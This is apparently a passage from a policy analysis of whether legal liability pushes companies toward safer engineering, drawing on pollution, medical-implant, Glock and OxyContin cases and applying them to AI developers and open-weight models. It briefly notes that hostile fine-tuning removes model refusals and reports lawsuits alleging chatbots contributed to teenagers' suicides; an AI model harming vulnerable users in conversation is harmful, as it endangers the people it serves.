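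Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when a parent company had to pay for its subsidiary's pollution. In areas containing about half the plants that reported toxic emissions, courts could make a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some places if it had the power to. Elsewhere, the government had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, holding that a parent is liable only if it has abused the corporate form or has itself operated the polluting site. The ruling therefore protected many parents in the areas that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

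Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this geographic split as a natural experiment. They compared the emissions that plants in the two halves of the country reported to the Environmental Protection Agency before and after the ruling, using reports from 1994 to 2003. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The comparison controlled for the parent company and the chemical, so a parent's general decision to cut costs, or a new fact about one chemical, shouldn't distort the result.

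Over the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Akey and Appel found that the affected plants made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment, but kept up simpler measures such as better record-keeping. Output and employment barely changed, so the increase evidently came from cutbacks in engineering rather than from higher production.

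The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. It was also stronger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood that the case mattered to parent companies, because the shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard it.

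This is probably the best evidence that moving liability up or down a chain of companies changes how much they spend on prevention. The change in pollution was modest, but the law had also changed only modestly, since subsidiaries still had to pay for cleanups as far as they could and other rules on toxic waste disposal still applied. A law that moved the whole loss might have a larger effect.

The ARCH Act would treat parent companies much as *Bestfoods* does, because a parent that stayed out of its subsidiary's decisions might escape liability. Akey and Appel's results suggest that this gap would reduce safety. Drafters could close it by making a parent liable whenever it had the power to control its subsidiary, as some courts did before 1998.

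The comparison is less helpful for judging how much prevention liability can bring about. A chemical company knows how to modify its equipment and can measure the result in pounds of waste. An AI developer can similarly filter its training data, but it can't build refusals that survive hostile fine-tuning.

Companies may also respond to liability by moving dangerous work into smaller firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that the number of small corporations doing hazardous work rose by roughly 20% after courts made it easier for American workers to sue over exposure to hazardous substances, as Marchand reports. They conceded that other legal changes of the time, including experiments with joint liability, may have contributed. Still, the finding makes it harder to rule out that an AI company would publish its riskiest weights through an affiliate with little money.

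### When suits reached the makers of raw materials

In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons began finding that the joints were breaking up inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay them.

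They and their spouses filed 651 suits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. Its total revenue from selling the polymer for jaw joints had been a few thousand dollars. Around the same time, recipients of silicone breast implants were suing the companies that supplied the silicone.

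The suppliers acted before the lawsuits were decided. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded that their customers indemnify them and prove in advance that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

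*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured how liability risk affected invention by comparing patents for medical implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants because their failures might have discouraged inventors. Liability risk therefore affected the remaining implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers, mainly through their suppliers. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices.

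Patients had read about the implant failures, so a drop in demand could also have explained the pattern. To check this, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies. The fall affected companies of all sizes but was smallest for the six with the most patents, which could better afford the insurance and indemnities that suppliers wanted.

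The suppliers' own research hardly changed. Patents for the affected polymers didn't fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a negligible part of the market for these materials. Nor did they rise significantly. Liability gave the suppliers a reason to make safer materials for implants, but it was far cheaper to stop selling them. (Patent counts can't show whether some of the research became more concerned with safety, so this is suggestive at best.)

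How an AI developer would respond to similar liability depends on how much it earns from the risky use. A developer that releases its weights for free resembles DuPont, because it may earn nothing from a company that modifies its model, yet could lose millions if that company has an accident. A closed developer that makes a tenth of its revenue from fine-tuning would be slower to stop offering it, though it might turn away medical start-ups. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt after an accident. They name artificial intelligence as a field where this could happen.

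DuPont also had little power to prevent the accidents. Vitek designed the joint, and DuPont had warned that its materials weren't made for medical use. An AI developer has more to do with the danger than a polymer maker does, because it trains the refusals that fine-tuning later removes. It could improve those refusals instead of withdrawing, an option DuPont lacked, but if it can't do so cheaply, its position is much like DuPont's.

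In 1998 Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, and the material isn't defective or dangerous. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss them from a lawsuit early, which matters because winning one can cost $40 million. Over the next 18 years suppliers invoked the Act five times and succeeded every time.

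Implant patenting recovered to its old level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the Act's effect, because other things could have changed in the meantime. But they found no later surge above the old level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the early 1990s were lost rather than delayed. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't fully account for the benefit of fewer faulty implants, so it can't show whether the lawsuits did more harm than good.

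An AI law copied from the 1998 Act would protect a publisher of open weights more readily than a closed developer that ran the fine-tuning on its own servers, because the closed developer might count as having taken part in production. Supporters of open weights might like such a law for that reason. However, the neighbour in the garden-shop case would argue that refusals which disappear after harmless training are a defect in the material, and the publisher would lose its advantage if courts agreed.

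Implants may also be an unusual case. Galasso and Luo point to two earlier studies in which greater liability was associated with more innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent a larger share of their sales on research. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors then had less use for devices that prevented injuries. The first finding is only a correlation, but together the two studies make it hard to claim that liability generally stops companies from inventing things.

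More recent work suggests that companies may keep inventing while releasing fewer new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. The companies being sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the affected category, but Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other device categories and no slowdown in patenting. After a lawsuit over an open-weight model, an AI company and its rivals might likewise continue their research but hold back their next releases.

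### Pistols that people convert to automatic fire

The Austrian gunmaker Glock faces a problem closer to an AI developer's than the makers of polymers and chemicals did. Those makers didn't expect anyone to remove a safety feature, but criminals can turn many Glock pistols into machine guns by replacing the plate at the back of the slide with a small device called a switch. The switch is illegal for almost everyone in the United States, but it is cheap, and people can make one with a 3D printer.

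Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, arguing that the company knew how easily people converted its pistols to fire automatically and could have changed the design. New Jersey and Minnesota sued that December. In October 2025, California enacted Assembly Bill 1127, which bans dealers from selling readily convertible pistols starting in July 2026. Later that month, news broke that Glock would discontinue many of its models and replace them with a new series.

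Glock must have started the redesign while the California bill was still before the legislature and the lawsuits were pending, because a gunmaker can't redesign a pistol in the couple of weeks between the law and the announcement. The company described the change as a simplification of its range. The order of events shows that redesign was feasible and that it followed legal pressure, but we can't use it to separate the threat of damages from the threat of losing the Californian market.

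California's law also sets a standard that a court can check, which is whether a known type of converter fits. That makes the standard easy to enforce and fairly easy to satisfy. A new part can block the existing switch, but someone may then design a switch that gets round it. It isn't yet clear how long the new pistols will resist conversion, and the old ones will keep working for decades. An AI safeguard tuned to a published test has the same weakness, because someone may find a way round it that the test doesn't cover.

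The pressure in this case came from limits on sales as much as from damages. A state can stop a shop from selling a pistol more easily than it can stop people from downloading model weights, so a statute modelled on California's would work better against companies that sell fine-tuning than against publishers of free weights.

### A painkiller that was harder to crush

OxyContin, a painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, releases an opioid slowly over about twelve hours. People who misused it learned to crush the pills, which released the whole dose at once. In 2010 Purdue replaced the original with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. This is about as close as another industry comes to a tamper-resistant AI safeguard, since the danger came from users who altered the product to remove a protective feature.

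Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill drove misusers to heroin by comparing states with different rates of earlier OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common, and the increase began immediately after the switch to the new pill. The researchers conclude that the switch largely caused the heroin epidemic of the following years.

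A switch to heroin might still have been an improvement if total deaths had fallen. In an earlier version of the paper, however, Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen faster in the most affected states. They suggest that people may also have moved to other opioids, including the more dangerous fentanyl. The safeguard may therefore have worked as designed without saving lives.

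Comparing states can show where deaths rose after the redesign, but it can't easily measure how many people never began misusing OxyContin because the new pill was less attractive, a benefit that would build up slowly. The study also covers only the redesign's effects, not whether liability led Purdue to make it.

Drug researchers call this kind of displacement the "balloon" effect, according to the American Economic Association, because pressing on a problem in one place makes it reappear in another. Alpert told the association that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

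The closest parallel in AI to someone who switched from OxyContin to heroin is an attacker who switches to a model with weaker safeguards. Patients who took OxyContin as prescribed had no reason to look for heroin when the manufacturer reformulated the pill, so the study provides little evidence against safeguards meant for careless users.

### How AI companies have responded to lawsuits

AI companies have begun to face lawsuits too, mostly over chatbots they run themselves. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Over the following months the company added protections for teenagers, including a separate version of its model. In October 2025, with more families suing, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.

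OpenAI acted faster. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT, and it launched parental controls about a month later.

As with Glock, the lawsuits weren't the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. Both companies also faced very bad publicity. Given the timing, the suits probably contributed, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

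Character.AI added safeguards, then withdrew the product from the riskiest group of users. Both companies could act quickly because they run their own models, and neither change makes a model harder to modify. These cases are evidence that AI companies respond to legal pressure, but poor evidence that they would respond by building tamper-resistant safeguards.

### Why the companies responded differently

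Companies seem to have changed their engineering when they knew how to and when the product was too valuable to abandon. Chemical plants cut back on process changes once their parent companies faced less liability, and Glock redesigned the pistols on which its business depends. DuPont had no engineering fix and almost no revenue at stake, so it left the market. An AI developer could face both situations, since it knows how to filter training data but not how to make refusals withstand tampering. Liability might therefore lead it to filter better and release fewer open models.

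None of these studies shows that a redesign made the public safer. Akey and Appel come nearest, because they found more pollution when companies did less to prevent it. The OxyContin redesign worked, but the deaths shifted to other drugs. The outcome seems to depend on whether the people causing the harm wanted the dangerous feature. Chemical companies don't particularly want to pollute, and people who live near their plants don't seek out more pollution.

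AI models are also easier to copy than all these products, so a safeguard that would be very successful on a pistol might achieve almost nothing on a model. Suppose a safeguard stops nine in ten attempts to remove it, and 50 people try independently. With pistols, about five of them would end up with a machine gun. With open weights, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and if that person publishes the modified model, the others can download it.

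Withdrawing a product also works differently for open models. When DuPont stopped selling its polymer, implant makers had to rely on their stockpiles, and the original OxyContin pills ran out as people took them. Downloaded weights never run out, so liability has to influence the developer before release. But most of the companies in these cases changed their behaviour only after a court ruling or a wave of suits.

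Modifiers are also spread around the world, while most of this evidence comes from comparing parts of the United States. A hospital can change its practices in response to a new state law, but a developer publishes the same weights everywhere and is unlikely to train a different model for one small state.

Shifting liability in a single state could backfire. Helland and colleagues (2018), cited by Galasso and Luo, studied laws that shifted liability from doctors to drug companies. They argue that if a company has to charge the same price everywhere, more liability in one small state can increase sales of a harmful drug there, because the price hardly changes but local doctors face less liability for prescribing it. Similarly, a small state that moved liability from AI deployers to developers might get the same models as before and less careful deployers.

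The effect of such a law would also be hard to study. Akey and Appel could compare plants under different rules, but a downloadable model is the same in every state. The best available comparison might be between the largest developers and the rest, using scores from a test such as TamperBench before and after a law that covered only the largest.

The implant study gives one reason to expect that AI liability would reduce innovation less than implant liability did. American device makers suffered because they couldn't easily replace DuPont's polymers, and the foreign companies that could suffered less. A start-up that loses access to an American open-weight model can download a Chinese one the same day, although an attacker can also do this.
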